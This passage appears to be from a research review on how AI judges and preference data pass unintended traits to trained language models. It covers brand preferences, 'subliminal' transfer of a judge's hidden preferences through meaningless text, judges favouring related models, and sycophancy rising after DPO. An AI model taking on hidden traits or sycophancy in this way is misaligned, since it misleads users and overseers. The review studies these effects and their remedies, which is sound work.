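Parikh (October 2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found a shift in brand choice, a subject the preference data hardly covers. When asked to name a running shoe brand, most of 102 models answered Nike. When users asked for a recommendation and then asked which one the model would pick, the most common answer was Brooks. The most common brand differed between the two kinds of question in 26 of 42 categories.

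To see when this preference forms, Parikh gave each checkpoint of three open models a list containing both brands and measured the probability of each. SFT barely changed the recommended brand's share, but DPO raised it by 24 percentage points in Olmo 3 7B (90% interval 16 to 33), 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B (7 to 25) and 11 in Tülu 3 8B (6 to 16). A search of Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for recommendation requests in these categories found the recommended brand in only three chosen outputs and one rejected output.

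GPT-4o was the only judge of Tülu 3's preference data, so Parikh could test whether the policy had moved toward GPT-4o's own preferences. In categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tülu's base model favored, DPO moved the policy toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o caused the shift. Parikh had to query the current GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that labeled the data. DPO also moved Tülu toward brands that models from every major lab recommend, and GPT-4o probably recommends many of them too. Olmo 3 showed no clear movement toward Qwen's brands, although Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen outputs in half the pairs. And when Parikh sampled answers from Olmo 3 7B instead of reading probabilities, its picks barely changed until the reinforcement learning stage.

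The shift extends beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO.

### Transfer through meaningless text

Real preference data may always contain some hint that a search misses, so two teams gave judges a known preference and had them assess only text unrelated to it.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had Qwen 2.5 7B continue sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, told that it loved a certain animal, served as the judge. For each prompt, the team labelled the sequence whose probability this instruction raised most as chosen and the one whose probability it raised least as rejected. When the animal was a cat, DPO on these labels raised the policy's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and reversing the labels lowered it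 by 7.9. The effect was weaker for pandas. The method requires the judge's token probabilities, and the team has only preliminary results for judges that write verdicts.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested GRPO on small Llama and Qwen models that wrote invented words or numbers. A judge built from the same model as the policy scored each output by the probability the judge gave it. Kim and Choi compared policies whose judges preferred different animals and found a statistically reliable shift toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable settings. The shifts were small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by 2% to 18%. In two of the settings, they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared.

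When Kim and Choi examined the clues, they found that judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and that mentioning an animal changed the probabilities a judge assigned to numbers. But these clues worked mainly within one model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any single setting with judges from the other model family or with larger judges.

In a repeat of the experiment, judges were told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. Some Qwen policies became slightly more likely to describe themselves as rude or harsh, with choices moving by at most one percentage point. In 2 of 12 settings, the policy ended up further from the judge's disposition. The experiments show that scores can pass on a preference that isn't visible in the text, but not that an ordinary judge giving verdicts on real answers would pass on much this way.

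### "AI flavor" and a judge that preferred short answers

The direction of an unintended preference depends on the judge and the outputs. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (November 2026) tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write less formulaic Chinese. "AI flavor" refers to habits such as repeated "not only… but even more" constructions and stacked formal connectives. Adding speech signals to training didn't help, so Qian trained the model with DPO on the verdicts of another language model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

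After training on 89 pairs, the model won 83% of held-out comparisons with the starting model, counting ties as half (95% interval 71% to 94%), and it almost stopped repeating itself. After training on 240 pairs, its median answer shrank to 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300 and the starting model wrote 237. The chosen answer was the shorter one in 68% of the pairs.

Qian's judge therefore had the opposite effect on length from the judges in most earlier studies. The evidence is limited to one judge, short essays and 24 held-out comparisons on eight prompts. The same judge supplied the training labels and the evaluation, and Qian could not confirm that people share its preferences.

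### Judges that favor related models

A judge may fail to detect habits that a policy has taken over from it, because it scores them as quality. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in evaluation. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, and had all three large models judge the results.

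The leakage score measures the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two judges, each with its own student. For Mistral 7B students, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The problem is therefore common but does not affect every pair of judges.

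Using a different model from the same family as the judge reduces leakage but doesn't always eliminate it. The score for the GPT and Gemini students fell to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which belong to older series.

A policy that learns from a judge's labels can still gain an unfair advantage with that judge, but a smaller one than if it had imitated the judge's answers. When Li and colleagues trained the policy on human-written answers and then used the large models only to label pairs for DPO, the score was 5.2%, much lower than with imitation.

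The judges did not recognize their students' writing (their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%), but a small trained classifier identified which student had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style accounts for part of the effect.

### The judge's standard includes what nobody wrote down

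Developers who use AI feedback for alignment usually write down what they want, as Bai and colleagues did with their 16 principles. But a judge has to choose between two outputs even when the principles don't favor either one, and the training program treats those choices like any others. For instance, two answers may be equally harmless but differ in tone. The policy then learns the judge's preference in tone along with the developers' view of harm.

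Delta learning uses the whole difference between two models, including traits that get worse with size, in place of a written standard. The Olmo 3 developers wanted the larger model's reasoning, but they also got its greater tendency to give way.

Human labels also contain unwritten preferences, and Shapira and colleagues show how labelers who like agreement can produce a reward model that favors it. But people's tastes differ, so some of them cancel out across a large dataset, while a single AI judge can apply the same taste to every pair.

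A policy can also take over good behavior from its judge. Tülu 3's original DPO stage, with GPT-4o as the judge, lowered the rate of abandoned answers from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the outputs with delta pairs on the same prompts, the rate rose to 27.0%. Developers need to test how their judge and generating models behave in situations the written principles don't mention, because the policy may learn that behavior.

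### What the remedies achieved

Qian's judge compared each pair of outputs in both orders, and only pairs with consistent verdicts were used in training, but the remaining labels still favored the shorter answer.

Matching lengths helped only partly. Qian trained on 90 pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, and the median answer was still only 121 characters long. Conversational style tends to be brief, so a policy that learns the style also learns to write less. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, a version of DPO that adjusts for length did not solve the problem for the fixed pairs of models either.

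Balancing a feature across a whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the stronger model uses more bold text than the weaker one in math answers and less in chat, the totals may match. Curci and colleagues point out that a policy can still learn to use more bold text in math and less in chat, because it can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Qian had more success with an SFT term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answers likely:

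loss = DPO loss − w · (average log probability per token of the chosen answer).

With w = 0.1, the median length was 156 characters and the model won 77% of held-out comparisons (95% interval 60% to 92%). With w = 0.3, the median length rose to 173 characters, but most of the improvement in style disappeared.

Widening the pool of generating models helped three of the four policies that Curci and colleagues tested. Gemma 2 2B's average benchmark gain, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. In Olmo 3, the judged pairs came from a varied pool and raised sycophancy less than the delta pairs did, but still by almost nine points.

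Using judges from several families should similarly weaken preferences that only one of them has. Kim and Choi's results support this indirectly, because different models attached the same trait to different outputs. Combining judges would not remove preferences they share, and Parikh's models agreed on many brands. None of these experiments trained a policy on the combined labels of judges from different families.

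For Olmo 3, Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that a method based on the model's internal activations had linked to sycophancy, but this had little effect on the sycophancy rate. Using fewer delta pairs lowered the rate to 14.3% with 10,000 random pairs and 27.3% with 50,000, but the policy also learned the intended preferences less well.

Other remedies target a preference that developers have already identified. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding an unwanted feature to the rejected answer in pairs where neither answer had it, so that the feature counts against an output. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses similar pairs to train the judge to ignore superficial cues. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its level before training.

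Li and colleagues tested ways to correct GPT-4's evaluations, using pairs with human verdicts. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student than wrongly preferred the other model. Warning GPT-4 in its prompt barely changed this difference, from 17.8 points to 18.3. Asking it to reason first lowered the difference to 15.6, and adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

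Developers can also check before training whether a judge's trait is likely to transfer to the policy. Kim and Choi have the judge score a sample of the policy's outputs twice, once when told to have a trait and once when told to have its opposite, then measure whether the favored outputs would push the policy toward the trait. In tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, this method identified the settings in which nothing would transfer and the initial direction of change in the others, though some later reversed.

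Checking each training stage shows which stage to repeat with different data, though it does not remove an unwanted preference. These checks led Blank and colleagues to Olmo 3's DPO stage and then to the delta pairs. But the result depends on the test. If they had used only challenges that named a wrong answer, they would have seen no increase, since the rate would have gone from 97.5% before DPO to 96.7% after it.
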